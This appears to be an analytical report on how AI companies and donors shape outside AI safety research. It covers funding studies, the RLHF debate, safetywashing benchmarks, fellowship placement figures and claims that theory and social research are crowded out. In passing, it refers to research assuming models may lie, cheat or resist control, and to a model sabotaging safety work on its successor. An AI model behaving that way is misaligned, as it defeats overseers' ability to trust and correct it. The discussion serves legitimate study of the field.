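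Company money could also have influenced the academics, but Strauss and colleagues did not measure who funded them. A university paper that Google paid for would count as a university paper. The six leading universities also do not represent all outside research. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which depend heavily on donors, would appear only when their researchers co-wrote a paper with someone at one of the eleven institutions.

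Strauss and colleagues also blamed concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. They argued that this concern leads researchers to look for danger in the model itself and neglect how businesses use it. They made this argument in the body of the 2025 paper and moved it into the abstract of the version in the journal IEEE Access (Strauss and colleagues, 2026), beside "commercial imperatives". The two causes call for different remedies. A law giving academics access to data would help if they avoid a topic because they lack data, but it would do little to change the mind of someone who thinks the topic matters less than human extinction.

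The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded this research. Its lead authors, who work for the AI Disclosures Project, recommend that companies disclose more data. Anyone who distrusts safety researchers for reaching conclusions that suit their funders has the same reason to distrust this research, but the accuracy of its counts depends on its method, not on who funded it.

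Even if outside research does neglect deployed products, that neglect fits poorly with the claim that the research serves those products, because a company would gain from outsiders' help with hallucinations. It fits better with a company's wish to look responsible, since a study of how its chatbot manipulates customers is bad publicity and a study of a hypothetical future model usually isn't.

### Whether company influence is the cause

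Direct company funding is easier to trace in AI research as a whole. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51%. But 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Together these figures imply that company-funded papers made up roughly 30% of the highly cited ones:

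(0.10 × 0.12) / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.51 × 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.02) ≈ 0.30

Company-funded papers also favored other company-funded papers in their citations, though only by about 2%. They cited newer work than unfunded papers did.

A comparison like this can show that company money and influence go together, but not that the money caused the influence. Companies may pick researchers whom others would have cited anyway, or pay for the computing that makes an impressive experiment possible. They may also favor fast-moving subjects, where researchers tend to cite recent papers. Nearly a third of the company-funded papers were about language processing. A stronger test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and check whether their topics then diverged.

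The study also covers all AI research, not only safety research, and its data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Acknowledgements would not show whether a researcher chose a topic in the hope of a job or early access to a model, so company influence could be wider than the funding figures suggest.

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) described how industry influence could work, rather than measuring it, using examples from tobacco, oil, soft drinks and social media. They argued that companies can withhold their unfavourable findings, publish the favourable ones, deny outsiders data, and fund academics whose views already suit them. The last method is the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner modelled.

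They also described "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for sound research on one cause of a problem so that people think less about another. This comes closest to the charge against outside safety research. Coca-Cola funded research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research linking asbestos to lung cancer. In their account, social media companies supported studies of how users spread misinformation, which drew attention away from the design of their platforms.

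Something similar could happen in AI. Strauss and colleagues complain that AI companies' risk disclosures focus almost entirely on malicious users and ignore harms from pursuing profit. However, much of the research that developers ask outsiders to do assumes that the model itself may lie, cheat or resist control, and a company that wanted to blame its users would be unlikely to choose that subject. Critics can answer that discussing dangerous future models distracts from the harm done by present ones, but they would need evidence that people who read about future dangers worry less about present harms.

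Examples from other industries show that these methods can work and suggest what to look for. But they can't establish how often AI companies use these methods on safety researchers, especially since philanthropies pay for much of the outside work. Those philanthropies don't sell AI products, although some of their donors' wealth depends on AI companies.

One outside group's experience offers anecdotal evidence that avoiding commercially useful work can hold researchers back. Jan Kulveit belongs to ACS, a research group in Prague that studies how complex systems of AI agents behave. He recalled that in early 2023 its members discussed several fairly obvious ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem as people do on paper. They decided not to write these ideas up and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks the group would have grown and become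 better known if it had pursued the ideas. Instead, it struggled to keep staff and raise money until its funding improved in 2026.

Nobody can check what would have happened to the other version of ACS. But Kulveit makes the persuasive general point that a researcher gets credit for a useful discovery and almost none for deciding not to make it. That would push outsiders towards work that companies can use, even if no company tried to influence them.

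### The dispute over training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the fullest test of the last claim in the charge, that commercially useful safety work does more harm than good. In the usual version, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Safety researchers did much of the early work on the method, hoping it would be a first step towards AI that does what people want. It also helped turn language models into assistants that people would pay for.

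Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, used RLHF as his main example in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of what he calls "pragmatic alignment". In his account, alignment researchers around 2018 had ambitious proposals for supervising systems more capable than people, including debate, but the engineering they did was mostly RLHF, which led to OpenAI's InstructGPT and then to ChatGPT. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic built similar assistants and also presented this as alignment research. Ngo saw little difference between these projects and what a far-sighted person would have done to make AI as capable as possible. He quoted the head of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

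Ngo was particularly struck by Anthropic's first paper, on a general language assistant. The company was building an assistant so that it would have something to align, rather than trying to make an existing one safer.

Ngo objected to how people had justified speeding up AI, though he did not claim to know that it had been bad for the world. A common argument was that progress now would use up easy improvements and so prevent a more sudden jump later. According to Ngo, people made this argument about whichever part of AI they wanted to work on, and assumed that some other part would keep overall progress slow. He thought arguments about what would otherwise have happened are so flexible that clever people can use them to defend almost any job that brings money or prestige. He included himself, since he had joined OpenAI partly for its prestige.

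Nearly everyone in this history worked for a developer at the time, so it isn't evidence that developers redirected outsiders. It is still relevant to outside research because outsiders accepted the same arguments. If a funder or a doctoral student treats anything called alignment as good for safety, developers don't need to persuade them that a particular commercial project counts as alignment.

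Paul Christiano, who led some of the RLHF work at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), arguing that researchers could not sensibly study harder problems without first trying the simple solution. Many machine learning researchers had doubted that training AI on expensive human judgments was practical. Showing that it was practical let researchers study its failures, and methods such as debate need the same techniques.

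Christiano also thought the commercial effect was small. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that other companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He did not defend everything called RLHF research, and wanted each project to show that it addressed a real alignment problem.

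Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's launch. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and estimated that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it much easier to try, and many people had not realised how far models had come since GPT-3.

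Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the total than it first appeared. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and guessed that holding back ChatGPT altogether would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the money would do more harm than an equal amount of ordinary AI investment because more of it would go directly towards general AI. He also worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

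They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success depended on RLHF, and the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI had trained one version of its model to imitate highly rated answers and the next with RLHF. Christiano thought the second version was a real but modest improvement, while another reader pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things at the same time. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which was reportedly trained without RLHF, behaved so erratically that Habryka thought nobody could sell it. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

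Ngo's own best number has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported that its human raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model over 100 times its size. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, noted that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please its raters, so the result probably exaggerated the benefit. Ngo later conceded that correcting for this could greatly reduce the apparent benefit. He still found it suspicious that Christiano had not discussed the result and had not mentioned ChatGPT in the original version of his defence.

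The claim that others would soon have developed RLHF anyway can't settle the dispute in Christiano's favor, because if it's true, his work did less good as well as less harm. One reader made this objection, and Christiano answered that doing something earlier, or differently, still matters. If so, the extra time that safety researchers had to study RLHF has to be weighed against the earlier arrival of commercial chatbots.

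A reader showed Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and a severe critic of mainstream alignment research, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF when it came out. Yudkowsky liked that the paper measured how the method broke down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

RLHF clearly helped developers' products, and Christiano has a good case that it also made later safety research possible. His estimate of a few days is only a guess, as he said. But his critics have not shown that the delay they wanted would have been long enough, or that researchers would have used it well enough, to outweigh what the field learned.

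### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Another way to tell safety research from product development is to check which safety scores improve whenever models become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 study, did this for many of the benchmarks that safety researchers used at the time. According to a summary by one of its authors in the discussion under *What just happened?*, about half of the benchmarks were highly correlated with general capabilities, including those that measured how well a model's answers matched human preferences.

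Developers already spend heavily on making models more capable. If a safety score rises along with capability, an outside researcher who works on raising it may add little, and a company can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* therefore recommends that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report how closely it tracks capabilities.

The recommendation is sensible, and the correlation helps estimate how much improvement would come without any dedicated safety work. But a benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. More capable models may be better at understanding what people want, and a hospital would care about that whatever the cause. A low correlation is little evidence that a benchmark is useful, since a test of something trivial could have one.

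The 2024 figures are old for such a fast-moving field. When their author cited them in the 2026 discussion, another reader asked for data on the models of 2025 and 2026. The overall pattern may well have continued. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an essay from March 2026, described models as becoming more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, including how well they followed their developers' written rules. It added that this improvement was too small for the higher stakes of the new capabilities. The essay offered impressions and no new measurements. If those impressions are right, the most valuable outside research would be on whatever does not improve by itself, such as resistance to deliberate attacks.

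### The developers' reply

Developers can answer that a safeguard works only if the people who build an AI system put it into that system. They are much more likely to do so if it is cheap, works with their existing methods and doesn't annoy customers. On this view, outside researchers who ignore what developers need may produce safeguards that no developer can use.

A weaker safeguard that customers like can reduce total risk more than a stronger one if more developers adopt it. As a rough example, suppose five developers each create the same amount of risk. One safeguard halves the risk from any developer that uses it, but it costs so much that only one does. Another reduces the risk by only a fifth, but customers like it and all five developers adopt it. The first safeguard reduces the total risk by 10% and the second by 20%.

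Two things could reverse this result. A law that made all five developers use the first safeguard would reduce the total by 50%. And if the second safeguard attracted enough extra money and sped up development enough to raise the underlying risk by more than 25%, it would do more harm than good, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Christiano and Ngo's other opponents think the effect on speed is far smaller. People who expect governments to regulate AI have more reason to develop expensive safeguards, though a government can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented.

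Sam Marks, who leads the Anthropic team that works on supervising systems whose output is hard for people to check, gave the most detailed reply to Ngo. He accepted that alignment research speeds up commercialisation. Many of the most visible flaws in AI products are alignment problems, he wrote, so a method that addresses deeper problems will very likely fix some of these too. He therefore considered the commercial benefit "far from decisive" and wanted Ngo to weigh it against what safety research had achieved.

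Marks thought this research had achieved a good deal. Today's models could cause great damage but mostly don't, partly because they refrain and partly because of safeguards. Many write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. He expected each generation of AI to help developers make the next one safe. If that plan has any chance of working, even a small reduction in how often a model sabotages safety work is valuable, because the developer will rely on that model to study its successor.

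He also defended usefulness as a scientific test. Researchers can easily persuade themselves that they have understood something about a model, and trying to use the supposed insight is a good way to check. They also had to try RLHF before they could judge a complicated method such as debate, because otherwise they would not know whether the debate itself had helped or only the human ratings used with it.

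Ngo replied that asking whether a method works gives a researcher very little information. He preferred research driven by surprising observations, and compared it to Darwin's interest in birds and beetles. Some interpretability research fits this description, as do some studies of how models generalise from their training. The two men disagree partly about how science makes progress, and that disagreement would remain even if AI were not a commercial product.

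The research that developers find most useful is not necessarily the research outsiders should do. A LessWrong writer known as Raemon argued that commercially useful safety work is probably "worse than useless" unless someone can give a specific reason to think otherwise. Raemon reasoned that companies will fix the problems they can see, because those problems embarrass them and drive away customers. Outside help would, on this argument, only bring those fixes forward, so companies would move faster and there would be fewer years to work on less visible problems before they become urgent.

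One reader replied that Raemon's argument treats two levels of alarm as the same. A problem may be obvious enough for a company to assign a team to it, but not nearly obvious enough for the world to stop and wait for a solution, and in such cases extra work could still prevent a disaster. The reader did accept a milder version of the argument, that the more obvious a problem is, the less difference one more researcher will make to it.

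Marks partly agrees with that too. He wrote that companies can often give production-facing alignment work to staff who don't especially care about safety. He also ranked several organisations outside the developers, including METR, Redwood Research and Truthful AI, among the better places for someone who wants to improve the world. His reply therefore supports outside research that developers could use but would not have done themselves. The case for outside funding is much weaker for research on flaws customers already complain about, because the companies have a strong reason to pay for it themselves.

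## Whether outside research works as a recruitment channel

Developers can also benefit from outside research by hiring the people who do it. Critics suspect that donors who mean to support independent work are partly paying to train these developers' future staff.

### From a mentor to a job

Many newcomers to AI safety start with a fellowship, a programme that pays them to spend a few months on a project under an experienced researcher. The mentor proposes or approves the topic. By the end, the fellow usually has a paper to show employers and a mentor who can serve as a reference.

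Employers put most weight on what a candidate's mentor tells them. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the main fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that many organisations had plenty of promising applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, so they were keen to avoid a bad hire. They learned more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague's praise, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They learned little from ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

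This gives employers influence over research they do not fund. A student can write an excellent thesis on an unusual subject, but if no employer knows the supervisor, the supervisor's reference will help little. To get a better reference, the student can join a well-known researcher's project, which will probably extend that researcher's existing work. Short fellowships also favour experiments that someone already knows how to run. Teichman found that employers strongly preferred people who could quickly carry out experiments on established agendas.

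That preference may not last. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected people who invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. He thought the field might already gain more from training such people.

Former fellows also report gaining both training and access to employers. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumés, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with getting them a mentor's reference.

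### Who chooses the mentors and topics

Two frontier developers run their own fellowships. Anthropic began with a pilot in 2024, and OpenAI (2026) announced a programme whose first fellows started in September.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly donors | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Mentors | Staff of companies, nonprofits and public bodies | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff |
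| Length | 10 weeks in autumn 2026 | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Intake | About 120 offers in summer 2026 | 10–15 in the pilot | No figure |
| Stipend | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | No figure |

MATS's donors include Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. MATS used a language model to screen out the clearly unqualified and grade the rest. The best then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS therefore influences research topics mostly by choosing the mentors.

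That influence is growing, because MATS now runs three programmes a year. If each were as large as the summer one, MATS would train about 360 people annually, while the whole field had roughly 600 technical workers in 2025. It does offer a theory track alongside experimental work, and in autumn 2026 it added a track for people who want to found organisations. In a job advertisement, *Impact Analyst*, MATS sought someone to collect data on what becomes of its fellows, partly to help it select mentors. If it counts jobs as successes, mentors who work on what employers already want will look more successful than other mentors.

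Anthropic picks both the mentors and the subjects for its fellowship. In its advertisement for the 2026 programme, it asked for experimental projects "aligned with our research priorities" and referred applicants to its list of recommended research directions for examples. Fellows can therefore get a stipend, about $15,000 a month for computing and the chance of a job for working on at least some of the problems on that list. Anthropic also sought applicants interested in working there full-time.

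The programme no longer covers only safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems, and both fields are also useful for building products.

OpenAI asked for work on subjects including safety evaluation, robustness, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. Its fellows get credits for using its models but no access to its internal systems, and Anthropic's fellows mostly use public models too. Other outsiders could therefore do much of this research if they had enough money for computing. Running the fellowships lets the companies choose the subjects and observe the researchers closely.

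### Where the alumni go

MATS usually says that 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but in its notice for summer 2026, the figure covers only people who finished before 2025. Ten percent had co-founded AI safety start-ups that were still active, though some of them may also be counted in the 80%.

Such a figure can include safety staff at AI companies, as an earlier survey shows. In 2024, MATS got answers from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. It counted 49% as working or interning on alignment or control and 29% as doing alignment research independently. Safety staff at AI companies generally chose the first category, so the 49% doesn't distinguish a researcher at Anthropic from one at a small nonprofit. Only one respondent reported working on AI capabilities, but two more did so in answers that arrived too late to be counted.

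The response rate was 46%, so about 85 alumni didn't reply. Of those who did, 78% worked on alignment, but the share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys. MATS's 2025 survey, with 123 respondents, has the same problem, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to take part.

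For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS. This avoided the problem of unanswered surveys but left out anyone who didn't list a fellowship on LinkedIn. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be working in AI safety, and most of those worked for nonprofits. Clay had no formal definition of safety work and, in his own words, was "eyeballing it a bit".

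When a reader asked how many had gone to frontier developers, Clay estimated that about 30, or 4.5%, worked at one but not on its safety teams. That is somewhat reassuring for donors who worry about paying to train people who make AI more powerful. He gave no figure for safety teams, the one critics of recruitment would most want.

Anthropic is much clearer about its own programme, reporting that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers and over 40% received a full-time offer. Some may have declined the offer, and Anthropic says many other fellows went on to safety work elsewhere. Even so, hiring is plainly one of the programme's purposes.

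### What would have happened otherwise

A high placement rate doesn't show that a programme caused the placements. MATS now makes offers to about one applicant in eighteen, and people who pass that selection might have found safety jobs anyway. Kidd, who directs MATS, said that many of the applicants it rejected were very capable, even when it accepted about 15%. He thought that without such programmes, junior researchers would move to a research hub on a small grant and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

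In winter 2023–24, MATS asked its scholars what they might have done instead of the program. Independent alignment research without a mentor was chosen by 24%, and a job at a technology company outside alignment by 21%. Scholars could choose more than one answer, and people are not very good at predicting what they would have done otherwise. A better test would follow the applicants whom mentors ranked just below those admitted. If they were doing much the same work as the scholars a few years later, MATS would be mainly identifying talent, while a large difference would suggest that it creates researchers.

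The same comparison would help to show whether fellowships reduce the number of outside researchers. Suppose that out of 100 fellows, 40 join companies, 50 do outside research and 10 leave the field. If 30 would have done outside research without the fellowship, the programme has added 20 outside researchers. If 60 would have done so, the same placement figures mean it has removed 10.

Teichman found a shortage of supervisors, so a company that hires one experienced researcher may also take away the places of several juniors whom that person could have trained. Company staff who mentor at MATS make up for some of this loss, but their fellows learn from people working on the company's problems.

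### Whether donors are subsidising company hiring

Donors pay for part of the route to a job at an AI company. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which tries to bring more people into the field, gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include MATS and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. Constellation manages applications for Anthropic's fellowship and provides desks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellows. If the companies cover the full cost of these services, Constellation isn't subsidising the companies, but they still benefit from having a donor-funded research community around their recruits.

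Anthropic's spending on its fellows gives an idea of what such training is worth to a company. It spends about $67,000 on four months of stipend and about $60,000 on computing for each fellow, or roughly $127,000 before counting the mentors' time. When a company hires somebody from MATS, donors have already paid for similar training and a long evaluation of the candidate. The companies can easily outbid the nonprofits for that person. One reader commenting on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year.

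Teichman's interviews support only part of the charge that outside research serves as a recruitment channel for AI companies. Jobs putting safety methods into products require years of industry experience, so companies mostly fill them with engineers they already employ. Fellowships lead mainly to jobs on research teams, which may publish work that outsiders can use.

Not all of Coefficient Giving's staff regard a company job as the best result. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), a member of its capacity-building team argued that many of the latest hires at large safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by founding groups that bring others into the field. The essay includes about ten hand-picked career histories. Marius Hobbhahn planned his research at MATS and then founded Apollo Research, which he says would not exist without the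 programme. Gabriel Wu went through a student safety group, a training camp and the nonprofit Alignment Research Center before joining OpenAI's alignment team.

The team's 2023 survey suggests donors influence careers well before people apply for jobs. Of 329 people working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, 60% named something the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. The team had found some respondents through the programmes it funded, which probably raised the figure. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), while only 2% named MATS, which was still new.

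### Joining a company and leaving one

Some people who join AI companies are already senior. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led Open Philanthropy's research on how AI might transform or endanger the world, left in late 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. He gave his reasons, and a long list of objections to them, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

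Carlsmith thought that specifying the character of increasingly powerful AI systems was important and that his background suited him to it. He also wanted to see up close what he had been writing about. He argued that a frontier company can do some things better than outsiders can, such as studying the strongest models, setting an example for the industry and warning credibly about danger. He believed that governments and companies should restrain AI development, but also that somebody has to learn how to make these systems safe, since a pause may not last.

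He conceded to critics that the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic was a real problem, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to speak against the company. He said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on adding to it. He felt worse when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, but noted that this comparison could mislead unless it also accounted for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusted arguments that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost.

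Carlsmith's terms of employment show what a well-known writer could negotiate. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely, including about AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He accepted shares in the company after a reader objected that owning them could bias his judgement. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he also gave weight to what he could donate and to his own security and freedom. He promised to keep reviewing the decision.

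One reader thought the essay made a better case for staying away. Carlsmith had written that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. The reader wanted him to campaign for an international treaty instead.

A year later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar appeal to everyone in Carlsmith's position. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, and that it sometimes conflicted with the goal of releasing the next model. He acknowledged that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he recalled that he had once played down the risks so he could continue research he loved, and he asked them whether they were doing the same. He was also recruiting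 for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which had just secured more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

Carlsmith and Bengio largely agree about the danger and the need to slow down. They disagree over how much a safety researcher can change a company from within, and a few public cases can't settle that.

Some insiders have left developers for outside organizations. Joe Benton, whom Anthropic had listed as a possible mentor for its fellows, moved from Anthropic to METR in 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't see how fast the technology is moving. He hoped to show that independent checks are possible. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier companies, according to Transformer. Two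 of Carlsmith's former colleagues at Open Philanthropy left in 2025 to join nonprofits, Forethought and Redwood Research, rather than a developer.

Unlike most career outsiders, people like Benton know from experience how a company makes decisions about safety. They could also provide the supervision that nonprofits lack. If even a few dozen senior researchers took Bengio's advice, outside organisations could train many of the capable applicants they now turn away.

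## Whether dissenting research is crowded out

Critics also say that favoured topics draw people and money away from dissenting research. By this they usually mean mathematical and philosophical theory, research on AI's present harms and social setting, or work supporting a halt to AI development.

All of these subjects are small compared with experiments on language models, but a subject can be small for other reasons. Reviewers may have rejected proposals on it because they were weak. Researchers may have neglected it long before the funder existed. Or they may have held back proposals because they expected them to be rejected, which is the anticipatory conformity described earlier.

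### What each explanation would leave behind

| Explanation | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Crowding out | After the money arrives elsewhere, the work shrinks or grows more slowly than similar work outside the funder's reach, and people who left it say they followed the jobs |
| Rejection on merit | Outside reviewers who don't know the funder's decision also score the rejected proposals low, and those that find money elsewhere achieve little |
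| Neglect that predates the funder | The subject was just as small before the funder arrived, and its growth rate did not change afterwards |
| Anticipatory conformity | Few proposals arrive, and the projects researchers describe in private differ from those they submit, especially if they lack secure jobs |

Critics often point to good projects that went without money, but a count of unfunded proposals can't establish whether dissenting research is being crowded out. Suppose 40 people a year propose projects on some subject and 10 get grants. The other 30 may have written weak proposals, or the subject may always have had little funding. If half of the 40 then decide that applying is hopeless, and there are still 10 grants, only 10 proposals go unfunded. The count has fallen by two-thirds although more ideas have been lost. It would fall by the same amount if those 20 people had taken jobs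 in a better-paid subject.

Defenders of the funders can also reply that new money enlarges a field as well as redirecting it. If a funder attracts 100 newcomers, 15 of whom take up theory, while 10 existing theorists leave for experimental jobs, the field has five more theorists than before, even though the 10 who left have given up work they may have thought more important. Critics who point to the departures and defenders who point to the growth could both be right. Someone would have to count the people working on each subject, using the same categories every year, to settle whether theory lost out overall.

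### Theory

In a 2026 online discussion, a critic of Coefficient Giving complained that the funder draws people out of theory. According to the critic, the funder is counting on AI systems to do much of the research needed to align later ones, so it pays for methods that make today's systems behave well enough to help. The critic argued that it can buy this work from academics who don't deeply understand the larger problem, and that it can judge the results fairly easily.

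The critic thought this plan was missing a step. If a system is about as capable as a person and only weakly aligned, people can't safely ask it to solve alignment until they understand the question much better themselves. That requires mathematics and philosophy, which the critic said Coefficient Giving underfunds. Promising people who would prefer to do theory therefore take experimental jobs they don't expect to matter. The critic had recently met two who had more or less burned out.

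According to the critic, the funder's size also leads others to assume that technical research is covered. The critic thought the imbalance might make the funder's AI safety grants harmful overall, because partly aligned systems could bring dangerous AI closer before anyone knew what to ask of them.

Two burned-out researchers are weak evidence, but their cases are relevant because they apparently wanted to do the neglected work and instead took the jobs that were available. Researchers could survey staff at donor-funded experimental groups about what they would work on if theory paid as well.

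Theory was a large part of the field before capable language models existed, so older neglect can't explain its position now. The experiments that those models made possible may explain it. The funder's refusals are also weak evidence about the merit of conceptual work, because the funder partly doubted its own ability to judge it.

Grants to Resolution and Tsimerman's institute fund some theory, as does the UK's Alignment Project. How far this answers the complaint depends on the theory. A proof about what a debate between two AI systems can guarantee might not satisfy someone who wants to know what goals a superintelligent system would have.

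A rival funder supports more of the older kind of theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, $258,000 for John Wentworth, $140,000 for the research group CORAL, $276,000 for Timaeus and just over $1 million for PIBBSS, which studies intelligence in biological and social systems. These grants total about $2.3 million, or 7% of the round, and about $1.2 million of that depended on recipients raising matching donations. At $150,000 a person, the full amount would employ about 15 theorists for a year.

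The critic's account of individual careers is therefore believable, and theory's share of the field has probably fallen. It is unknown whether fewer people do theory than would have without Coefficient Giving.

### Present harms and social context

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in the journal Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued for a broader field of AI safety. They thought a purely technical agenda was inadequate because AI's dangers also depend on the people and institutions around it. In their view, technologists alone should not decide which risks matter.

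This is an objection to who sets the agenda, and it would still apply even if AI safety donors had never drawn anyone away from social research. Evidence of crowding out has to come from the researchers themselves.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, asking what stops them from doing more "human research". The term means research that collects data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued this work more than they practised it.

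Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Worries about careers and publication averaged only about 1. Shortages of time, money and participants affected researchers about equally across disciplines, from technical fields to the social sciences.

The interviews suggest that money matters so much because some kinds of research cost far more than others. One researcher lost a major grant and had to drop a neuroscience study, costing about $300,000, of how people interact with AI. Another interviewee said computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. At those prices, the money for one study of people could fund 300 computational papers. Many researchers would therefore choose computational work even if no funder preferred it.

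Bo and colleagues also found anticipatory conformity, but researchers were often trying to please supervisors and colleagues. A doctoral student whose adviser cared about benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided studying people because she feared others would dismiss the work as "'woman' research".

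Some of the neglect reflects disagreement about merit. Technical researchers favoured human methods less strongly than sociotechnical researchers, and interviewees from several disciplines said existing experiments on people were badly designed. One interviewee complained that "the safety groups have money and presence", but another, who reviews grant applications, saw funders becoming more open to social research.

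The sample is limited because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and most interviewees already had some connection to human research. Research on people also differs from research on present harms, much of which uses existing records. Still, the results offer little support for the idea that AI safety donors drew researchers away. They point more to expensive studies, limited training and unsympathetic supervisors.

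Researchers who study AI's present harms also have their own donors. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, launched a joint fund called Humanity AI in May 2026. *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a grant-listing company's blog, reported that $8 million of the fund's $18 million went to its first twelve grantees. The full $18 million is about 4% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025, though the foundations also make grants separately.

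Coefficient Giving also funds some work adjacent to AI safety. In June 2026 it offered $10–30 million for research, policy and other projects on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The call was not for building new AI tools, according to ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The money came under global health and wellbeing, so a count of AI safety grants could miss it.

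The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants show how hard it is to tell a shortage of money from a shortage of good proposals. That year the fund ran a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track, each with three recommenders and an expected total of $2–4 million. The Fairness Track's recommenders directed $1.8 million, while the Freedom Track's directed $14 million. Perhaps fewer good fairness projects applied, or perhaps the funder, Jaan Tallinn, trusted that track's recommenders less. Applications that targeted fairness alone received $3.6 million from all tracks combined, twice what the Fairness Track directed, so recommenders in other tracks must have supported some of them. The fund kept both tracks for 2026, according to its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

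### Work in favour of a halt

Research in support of a halt includes studies of how governments could verify a treaty, keep track of AI chips or enforce a limit on training. Campaigning for a halt isn't research, but it competes for money from some of the same donors, and people who complain about funding rarely distinguish between the two.

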